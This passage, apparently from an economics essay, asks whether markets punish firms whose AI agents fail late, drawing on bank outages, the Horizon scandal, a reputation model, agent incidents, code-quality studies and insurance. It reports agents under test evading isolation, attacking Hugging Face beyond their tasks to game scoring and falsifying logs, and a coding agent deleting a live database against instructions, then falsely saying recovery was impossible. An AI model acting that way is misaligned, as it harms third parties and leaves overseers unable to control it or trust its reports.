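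Others blamed security fixes prompted by AI. AI models now find security flaws much faster than people did, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers use similar models to exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed fixes of this kind (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*). Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) excerpts a newspaper report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. The claim gained support on November 24, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security fixes for recent banking problems (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

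Both accounts may be right, because a fix can contain an ordinary bug and still go out untested in the rush. But they have different implications for customers, who should leave a bank if it alone tests its software badly but would gain little by moving if every bank has the same large number of fixes to make. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws found by a single AI model.

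Some of these outages may be a sign of care. In an interview with Forlini, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the fixes to road repairs, saying that closing a cracked bridge is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. Suppose one bank installs 500 urgent fixes and goes down for an afternoon, while another puts them off and keeps running. Customers who judge by outages will move to the second bank, which is more likely to lose their data to hackers a year later. Customers can identify the cause of a failure correctly and still reward the wrong firm, because they see the disruption from installing fixes before they see the harm from delaying them.

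Managers face the same distorted comparison. Goldstein, a former technology chief at a hedge fund, used to wait for other companies to find out whether a fix broke anything. He thinks companies can no longer wait, and observes that nobody gets credit for an outage that didn't happen. He cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said pressure for fast, cheap delivery had forced them to compromise in areas including security.

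### Horizon: twenty years of blaming the users

Customers may also have a reason not to look for the cause of a failure. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing cash. When Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, many of them made up the difference from their savings. Others were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon data, and some went to prison.

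The Post Office was Fujitsu's customer, but the sub-postmasters bore the harm. They could not choose another accounting system. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else had reported similar problems, and it collected their repayments. As convictions accumulated, the Post Office had more to lose by admitting that the software was at fault, because an admission would cast doubt on all the earlier cases.

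The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. In December 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. The first report of a public inquiry, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

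Fujitsu lost little business in that time. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, public bodies connected to the Treasury gave it contracts worth about £1.4 billion after the 2019 judgment. In January 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, Fujitsu said it would stop bidding for new government work during the inquiry, with exceptions such as work for existing customers. It also acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, but by mid-2025 it had paid nothing toward the more than £1 billion that the government had paid to victims.

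The Post Office itself kept renewing the Horizon contract. Thousands of branches needed a working system every day, and they had no other. The Post Office tried to replace Horizon with a system from IBM in the mid-2010s, but that project ended early. Its later attempt to build its own system ran late and over budget.

Pension scheme members are in a similar position to the sub-postmasters. Their employer chooses the firm that runs the AI agent, and an employer that must make up any shortfall in the pension fund has a reason to believe the agent over a member who remembers working three years more than the agent counted. But an employer that suspected its agent could recalculate one person's pension by hand, and one clear error would justify checking the rest. The Post Office could also have investigated the sub-postmasters' shortfalls much earlier if it had wanted to know.

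### Returning under another name

Fujitsu had to answer for Horizon under its own name, but some operators of AI agents may be able to stay anonymous. Software developers have proposed public standards that let an agent register on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and collect ratings and payments there without revealing who controls it. The operator of an agent with a bad record could then register it again under a new identity.

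*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how well reputation works under these conditions. An agent has a rating and a track record that shows how much evidence supports the rating. Better ratings and longer records bring it more business. In each period it can either work honestly for a fee or take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

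Reputation pulls in both directions here. A trusted agent has more future fees to lose, as in Klein and Leffler's theory, but it also has more money within reach. Let *f* be the fee per dollar handled, θ the share of each dollar the agent could take, and β the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever

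θ > f/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on a steady dollar of business.

Under the model's standard settings, an agent charges a 6% fee and can take 70% of the money it handles. Suppose the most trusted agent handles $1 million a period, re-entry costs $50,000 and β is 0.9. That agent cheats because it can take $700,000, while its fees are worth $600,000. An agent that handles $200,000 can take $140,000 instead of earning fees worth $120,000, but the extra $20,000 doesn't cover the cost of re-entry. Agents cheat once they handle more than about $450,000. An agent could therefore serve small customers honestly for years and cheat once large ones trust it.

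Successful AI agents could cross such a threshold quickly because they can do many jobs at once. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated marketplace, agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work when they had capacity for it. The concentration of work, measured from 0 (all agents get equal amounts) to 1 (one agent gets everything), fell from 0.70 with one kind of job to 0.24 with 64.

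One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In the example, a deposit of about 8% of the money it handles would keep even the largest agent honest, if tying up the deposit costs 3% of its value per period. But Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents put less effort into quality when required deposits are larger, because each additional customer is worth less to them. They also find that forcing a cheat to start from nothing generally deters cheating more than letting it continue with a damaged record. The threat is weak only if a new identity soon attracts as much business as the old one.

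The model covers deliberate theft by an untraceable agent, a very different case from a registered pension firm whose agent misreads a rule. But the firm's owners could close it and open another under a new name, or sell the same agent as a new product. Employers that checked only the new firm's record would find nothing wrong.

In the model, cheating damages the agent's reputation by the next period. A longer delay would make cheating more attractive. Suppose β is 0.95 and a period is a year. The largest agent's fees are then worth $1.2 million, more than the $700,000 it could take, so it stays honest. If it could hide the theft for fifteen years, perhaps because it also writes the account statements, it would keep the $700,000 and collect further fees worth about $610,000 today. Cheating would then pay better than honesty, even if every customer left as soon as the theft was discovered.

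## AI agents since 2025: immediate failures and delayed ones

An AI agent that hides a theft for fifteen years is still hypothetical. Most agent failures that became public in 2025 and 2026 did their damage within seconds or days, and people noticed almost at once. Market selection should work best in such cases, so it matters how much business the responsible firms lost. Slower failures are harder to study, but open-source projects keep a public history of every change to their software, so researchers can follow agent-written code for months after it goes into use.

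### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent twelve days building a program with an agent from Replit that writes and runs software on request. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted data from his live database. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that he could not restore the database to its earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data himself.

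Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and quickly announced new safeguards. Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its tools for undoing changes and let users plan with the agent without giving it access to their code. NDTV (2025) reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. For most businesses, a refund of fees would cover only a small part of the cost of losing a database.

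Replit suffered no visible loss of business. Less than two months after the deletion, it raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and reported that its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in under a year. Most of that growth came before the deletion, so some customers may have left afterward, but the incident evidently didn't deter investors.

The second case did more harm. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. It stored its data with the cloud company Railway. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

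It was clear within minutes what had happened, but several firms could share the blame. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. PocketOS was arguably also at fault, because its set-up let a coding agent reach live data. Some of its customers had little choice about staying because, Crane wrote, they could not operate without its software.

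Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. Crane replied that he had always loved Railway's tools and wanted to help improve them. The published accounts mention no customers leaving Railway, Cursor, Anthropic or PocketOS, though a few departures would be hard to see from outside.

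In both cases a public complaint reached the vendor's chief executive, and the vendor changed its product within days. Market pressure was probably part of the reason, because ignoring such a complaint would have frightened the vendor's other customers. But the vendor kept its market share after fixing the product. A rival that had separated its databases from the start would have had that advantage over Replit only until Replit copied it. When failures are quick and easy to understand, good safeguards can spread without careless firms going out of business.

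### Who closed Cruise?

One AI company did close after an accident, although it ran robotaxis rather than coding agents. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars in other states. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

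The regulator took Cruise's cars off the road, and an investor later decided that bringing them back wasn't worth the cost. Passengers could no longer choose or reject Cruise after the suspension, so nobody knows how many would have left. The investor's decision was a form of market selection, but the regulator had already deprived Cruise of revenue and given its competitors time.

The main competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars also had faults. In December 2023, two of them hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, because they wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo corrected the software, issued a recall and kept its permits. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025.

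Those rides reflect customers' choices, and the two companies are a fair example of a slower, more cautious firm outlasting a hastier one. But passengers could choose Waymo only because Alphabet had paid for years of losses, which is again Friedman's exception for firms with outside money. The outcome also depended on cameras recording the failure and a regulator being able to act on it within weeks. A pension regulator would have no such recording of a miscounted career break.

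### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization.

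OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to pass anyway. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

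This was misalignment rather than brittleness, because the agents pursued a passing score in ways OpenAI had not intended. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If a pension agent did the same, a careful firm's logs would be much less useful for finding the cause of an error fifteen years later.

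The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and some of the agents' activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI lost

Customers did not visibly punish OpenAI. Its revenue from July to September, the quarter of the intrusion, reached $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) links the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work. Business customers have the most reason to worry about what an agent might do inside their systems, yet Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that sales to them had more than doubled since July.

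OpenAI's results were weaker in the autumn. Mills's sources had put its annual recurring revenue at almost $70 billion, but *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reported that the figure had since fallen to about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

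The slowdown started more than two months after the intrusion, and lower prices, competition or the delay of a new model could also explain it, so blaming the intrusion would be rash. The strong summer doesn't prove that no customers left. Growth of nearly 50% implies revenue of about $6.7 billion in the previous quarter. If customers who accounted for 3% of that had left over the intrusion, OpenAI would have lost about $200 million a quarter, and the growth would have hidden the loss.

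Customers had some reason to stay, because the agents had attacked another company rather than OpenAI's clients, and it wasn't obvious that any other supplier would be safer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. The attack doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

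Legal action took longer than the vendors' responses in the database cases. On November 16, four months after the intrusion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he calls the company a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

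Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If the demand for profits succeeded, a developer could lose the money it had made from carelessness even if its customers stayed. But no court has tested Bonta's allegations, and a judge would have to work out which of OpenAI's profits came from taking too much risk.

Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had decided to drop the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

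Company policy is the most direct explanation for this, because no customer had used the model and no court had forbidden it. But OpenAI had recently had to explain a very public intrusion, and the policy may reflect its managers' fear of another intrusion, a lawsuit or the loss of business customers. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these fears mattered.

The decision shows how an internal test can remove the lag, since OpenAI bore the consequences of the model's faults before release instead of after a disaster. But such testing can also put a developer at a disadvantage, because a rival that released a similar model without it would have faced no competition from OpenAI's model for customers that autumn.

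### Faster code that is harder to change

Code can also work well at first but be so convoluted that later changes take longer or introduce errors. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for these delayed problems in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS later used. Many such projects store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and the file's date shows roughly when they adopted the tool.

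He and colleagues found 806 of these projects, matched them with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file, and compared how much the two groups changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, keeps a general trend in open-source programming from looking like an effect of Cursor. It assumes that both groups would have developed in the same way without the tool.

In the first month, adopters of Cursor wrote roughly three to five times as many new lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% on average, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both increases persisted. A manager who reviewed Cursor after six weeks would have seen a large increase in output, but after six months would have seen an ordinary pace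 of work on a more complicated program.

Warnings increased largely because there was more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the codebase and the pace of development, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. They found that more complex projects add less code later. But by their estimate, complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's speed gain, so added complexity can't explain why the gain vanished so soon. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and used the tool less.

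The study is limited because it relies on an instruction file, which shows that someone tried Cursor but not how much the team used it. The adoptions also date from 2024 and early 2025, when the tools were much weaker. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis with agents that can write and submit a complete change on their own. Complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%. Where agents were a project's first AI tool, developers saved 36% more changes to the code each month. Teams that already used an AI code editor had no significant gain in speed. Complexity in those teams' projects had started to rise before they adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

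The averages cover both careful and careless teams, whose results differed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects by whether the team had stored written rules for its AI tools, such as coding standards, in the project. All groups sped up by similar amounts, saving 28% to 38% more changes. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such rules and by 27% with them.

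As with the two pension firms, a client who judged these teams by their output in the first few months could not tell them apart. The comparison also offers some hope, because the better teams worked just as fast and needed only a few pages of rules. If careful work costs no more than careless work, a careless firm can't undercut a careful one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues caution that the rules may not explain the difference, because teams that write them may be more disciplined in other ways or use better models.

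### Does agent-written code need more repairs?

A complexity score is only a proxy for harm. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) looked at what developers had to fix. They followed every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when and why a later change altered or removed it.

Developers changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but bug fixes were 49% more frequent for the agents' lines. That estimate is imprecise, since the data are consistent with any increase from 5% to 112%. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The maintenance burden from agent-written code was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review.

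Other studies found contrary evidence. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by AI with 508 written by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human files. Over at least six months, bug fixes made up 12% of changes to the AI files and 17% of changes to the human files. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which followed about 649,000 lines in 215 projects, also found that developers did not modify agent-written code sooner than human-written code.

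But a file that nobody changes may still have faults. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid changing AI-written code because they find it hard to understand, or that nobody may be running it. In either case, a fault could remain for a long time without appearing in the statistics.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far these conflicting results depend on the researchers' methods. They analyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most comparisons. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted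 for the tendency of lines in one project to change together, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

They also re-ran the designs of five published studies on their own data, and each result changed when they changed a single choice of method. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how changes were classified as meant to fix a fault. The extra 49% is therefore plausible but not established.

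These researchers had every line of code, its author and the date of every change, yet they still disagree about whether agents' code needs more repairs. An employer choosing between two pension firms has far less information. If buyers can't trace delayed costs to a particular tool, they can hardly punish its vendor for them.

### Outages that managers attribute to AI

Survey results are more alarming. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software (Stokel-Walker 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Of these, 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

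Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits when managers worry about bugs. The 81% may also sound worse than it is, because a company with a 24% chance of at least one such incident each month would have an 81% chance of at least one in six months. The figure doesn't show how long a typical incident lasted or how many incidents the same companies had from human-written code.

The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it, and 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. If those 79% are right, many companies are accepting the risk of delayed failures without getting the speed that was supposed to justify it. They keep buying the tools, perhaps because the time saved in writing code is easier to see than the time lost in debugging it.

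### Can later models repair earlier faults?

Optimists can reasonably argue that AI models improve quickly, so a newer model may find and correct an older one's mistakes before they hurt anyone. A long delay would then help by leaving more time for the correction.

Suppose the pension firm's agent miscalculates 1,000 records, and each year a newer model rechecks all of them and corrects 30% of the remaining errors. If members noticed errors after one year, 700 would remain. If they noticed after fifteen years, only about 5 would. Checking the records by hand would cost more than this, and the firm would have little need to be careful when it first used the agent.

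The result depends on the newer model not repeating the older one's misreadings of the rules. If 200 of the errors come from a misreading that every later model repeats, about 204 errors remain after fifteen years. The firm must also be willing to look for errors. It may have to pay this year for an error it finds this year, so a careless firm could prefer to leave the records alone, much as the Post Office preferred not to investigate Horizon.

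The best evidence on repairs comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They scanned about 302,600 changes that AI tools had made to 6,299 open-source projects and identified 484,366 problems that these changes introduced. They found that 22.7% of the problems were still present in the latest version of the project.

If later models were steadily clearing up old mistakes, the oldest problems should be the least likely to remain. They weren't:

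| Time since the AI tool introduced the problem | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

Developers seem to either fix a problem fairly soon or leave it. The comparison is rough, because the older problems came from different tools and projects, and the scanning program's warnings were sometimes wrong.

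The results also depend on the kind of problem. Liu and colleagues found that AI tools removed 439,817 minor flaws that make code harder to maintain and added 432,748. But the tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. They were better at tidying code than at repairs that require understanding what the program is for, and dangerous late failures are more likely to need such repairs.

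People still did most of the repair work. Sawada and colleagues attribute 83% of the later changes in AI-written files to human developers, and Rahman and colleagues found a human majority under every method they tried. Xia and Miller's data are more favorable to agents, which made almost half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

These data all end by mid-2026, so they may understate what the newest models can do. The rush of security fixes at American banks in November shows that AI can now find old flaws on a large scale, including many that people introduced without noticing. However, hurried fixes can also cause outages.

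Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents respond to outages, and thinks the agents will often succeed. But he predicts that an agent will one day meet a problem it can't handle, make it worse by trying to fix it, and leave people to deal with both the original problem and the damage it added. He also doubts that more capable agents will be easier to predict, citing the Hugging Face intrusion. This is a forecast by an engineer who writes about system failures, and the incident he predicts may never happen. The intrusion does support his doubt about predictability, because the agents together did things that none of them could have done alone, and their developer had not expected it.

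The optimist's argument is strongest where the original material survives and someone will pay to reread it. Source code survives, and pension records usually do too. But rereading can't repair the harm once an agent has leaked a company's secrets or a pension scheme member has retired early because of a wrong forecast.

### Nineteen months of evidence

None of this evidence can show how markets treat an AI agent whose failures take several years to appear. Xia and Miller began their study in May 2025 because agents contributed little open-source code before then, and December 2026 is only nineteen months later. The deletions, the robotaxi crash and the intrusion are public because they were quick and conspicuous. If a pension agent had gone into use in May 2025 and miscounted career breaks ever since, it would be missing from every study and survey described here, and its vendor would still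 be winning customers with no recorded failures.

Nineteen months after Takata began making its ammonium nitrate inflators, none was yet known to have ruptured on the road.

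## Making late losses count at the time of deployment

If Takata's investors or insurers had understood ammonium nitrate as well as Autoliv's chemists did, they could have charged Takata for the risk while it was still winning orders. Charging for risk this early would solve much of the problem that late failures cause. The careless pension firm would lose its price advantage in its first year, and the careful firm wouldn't have to survive fifteen years of undercutting before its rival faced any losses.

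### How much checking a firm will pay for

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy in which AI agents do work cheaply but people can check only part of it. A firm in their model chooses a budget *B* for checking so as to minimize

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L.

C(B) is the cost of checking. L is the amount of work the agents do, s(B) is the share of that work the budget can check, and τ measures how well the agents' aims match their users', from 0 to 1. The product (1 − τ)(1 − s)L is the bad work that gets through unchecked, and ℓ is how much of the resulting harm falls on the firm itself, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, fines or a damaged reputation.

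The firm raises its budget until another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar:

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L s′(B).

The firm therefore checks more when it runs more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned. If ℓ is close to zero, so is the right-hand side. Every check then costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm cuts the budget to the lowest level it can.

Suppose the pension firm's agent would cause $10 million of harm a year if nobody checked its work. The first $1 million spent on checks prevents 63% of that harm, and each further million prevents 63% of the remaining harm.

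| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Checking budget | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.3 million | 90% |
| 50% | $1.6 million | 80% |
| 20% | $0.7 million | 50% |
| 10% or less | Nothing | None |

If a firm must pay for all the harm fifteen years later, an 8% discount rate reduces the present value of the bill to 32% of the full amount. The firm then spends $1.15 million on prevention and prevents 68% of the harm. A government that discounted at the same rate would choose the same budget, so the delay alone doesn't make the firm careless. But if the firm also has a one-in-ten chance of closing each year, it has only a 21% chance of surviving to pay. The expected present value of its bill then drops to about 6.5% of the full amount, and it spends nothing on prevention.

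Catalini and colleagues also assume that checking costs more when the lag is longer, because an expert who approves a long-range plan takes on years of responsibility for it. This assumption fits an investment strategy better than a pension record, which someone can recalculate for the same $20 no matter when an error would have surfaced. They only sketch this part of their theory and don't test it on data.

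They expect that once firms have to pay for failures, suppliers will compete on how much liability they can take on, and will sell guaranteed results instead of agents. This would suit large companies. A careful start-up with $5 million in assets might know more about pension rules than its rivals and still be unable to offer a guarantee that an employer would trust.

### Can investors punish a failure in advance?

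Investors can sell before a failure happens. When Kerr-McGee was separating its chemicals business, one group of bidders offered $900 million less for it with the old pollution liabilities than without them, even though much of that liability lay years in the future. A firm's share price can therefore fall before a late loss arrives, provided investors know about it.

Theory explains when to expect them to be right. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that if people can trade on every possible future event and are equally patient, the market selects for those with more accurate beliefs. Suppose a kind of failure has a 10% chance of happening each year. A realist believes this, while an optimist puts the chance at 1%. They start with equal wealth, and each year both divide all their money between bets on "failure" and "no failure" in proportion to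 the probabilities they believe. In a year without a failure, the optimist's wealth grows by 10% relative to the realist's. After five such years he is 61% richer than she is, but one failure then leaves him with about a sixth of her wealth. After a century with ten failures, he would have less than a millionth of it.

The realist wins only because the bets keep settling. With a fifteen-year lag, no bet on the agent that the pension firm deploys in 2026 settles before 2041, so the optimist loses nothing until then. The firm would still pay something in 2026, because the price of the bet would lie between the two investors' estimates, but it would pay too little for as long as optimists had much of the money.

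In practice nobody can place this bet. Blume and Easley found that selection can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on some events. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain that an investor with accurate beliefs can take money from one with mistaken beliefs only if some market lets them bet on what they disagree about. They prove that in incomplete markets, investors with wrong beliefs can survive and influence prices, even if they are also less patient.

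For example, suppose the pension firm's shares would become worthless after either a recession or the discovery of a faulty agent. One investor puts the chance of a recession at 9% and that of a faulty agent at 1%. Another puts them at 1% and 9%. If neither minds risk, both would pay the same price for the shares, so the investor who is right about the agent can't profit from that by trading them.

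A short seller, who borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, also needs the truth to come out soon. Suppose she sells at $100 and the price rises by 10% a year until investors discover the fault, then falls by 80%. If that happens after one year, she makes $78 before fees and interest. If it happens after fifteen, the price climbs to $418 before dropping to $84, so she makes only $16, and she has to cover a paper loss of more than $300 along the way, by which point most short sellers would have given up.

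Share prices help careful firms survive by making capital more expensive for careless ones. But if a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, even fully informed investors would charge it only for what its owners could lose, not for the rest of the harm. Small firms are also often private, with no traded shares. If investors can't see these firms' safeguards, the careful ones pay as much for capital as the careless ones.

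### Insurance and the date of the harm

An insurer that takes over a firm's liability has a reason to examine the firm's safeguards. Katzman (1987), in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, an economist's study of pollution insurance, calls fire insurance the best example. Fire insurers research safety, inspect buildings and charge less for safer ones. Insurers can also be more realistic about risk than engineers. A prominent engineering estimate implied a 1.5% chance of a reactor meltdown in 500 reactor-years, while the nuclear insurance pool's premiums implied 27%. The near-meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the insurers' figure look more plausible.

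When the lag is long, it matters a lot which year's policy pays. An occurrence policy covers harm that occurs in the policy year, whenever the victim claims. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive in the policy year, even if the harm began long before.

Suppose the pension firm's work in 2026 has a 2% chance of leading to a $50 million claim in 2041. Under an occurrence policy, the firm's 2026 insurer would owe that money. At a discount rate of 8%, it should charge about $315,000 upfront for the risk, plus its own costs. If the firm's safeguards halved the risk, the $315,000 should halve too. Market selection needs an early charge like this to filter out agents that fail late. Under a claims-made policy, the 2026 insurer owes nothing for a claim made in 2041, so it has little reason to ask about the agent. The 2041 insurer will ask, but by then it will be too late for the firm to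 change the work it did in 2026.

Katzman saw that claims-made policies could favor the wrong firms. A new chemical company had no old waste that might lead to claims, so it could buy cover more cheaply than an established one. He worried that "fly-by-night" firms would drive older companies out of business this way. Similarly, a careful pension firm with ten years of records could pay more for cover than a careless newcomer. The careful firm could also lose its cover when it needed it, since it would have to find an insurer every year until its last error had surfaced.

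Insurers have good reasons to prefer claims-made policies anyway. They don't have to predict what courts will award in fifteen years, and it is clear which insurer has to pay. Professional liability policies, the kind most likely to cover a pension error, are usually claims-made. Katzman suggested long contracts between one firm and one insurer as a compromise. If the contract lasts more than about ten years, the difference between the two kinds of policy is small.

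### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many losses caused by AI because they didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. Insurers had not designed or priced these policies for AI, so a firm that checked its agents had no reason to expect a lower premium than one that didn't.

Insurers began to withdraw this cover in 2025, when W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies including professional and fiduciary liability. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include any trained model that can produce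 text, images, audio, video or code.

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but nobody knew how many would adopt them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and that no clear standard existed. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

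Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one faulty product. An insurer that covers two pension firms using the same base model faces the same problem.

An insurance exclusion leaves the firm to bear the risk itself. A deployer with $2 billion in assets then has more reason to be careful, because it will pay for its own failures. The exclusion changes little for a start-up with $5 million, except that its victims can no longer collect from the insurer. Exclusions therefore strengthen the premise that the careless firm bears the loss, but weaken the premise that it can pay.

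Some companies have started to sell insurance for AI instead. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy for AI products that perform worse than the insurer expected from an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and combines it with audits and insurance. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects other insurers to charge extra for AI risk too, partly because customers dislike broad exclusions.

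Such policies could help employers choose a supplier, since a firm's premium would show how a well-informed outsider rates its agent. They suit some faults better than others. If an agent starts to make more mistakes after an update, it is clearly performing worse than its assessment indicated. This is harder to establish for an agent that has misread the rule on career breaks since its first day, unless the assessor happened to test that rule.

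### When insurers undercharge

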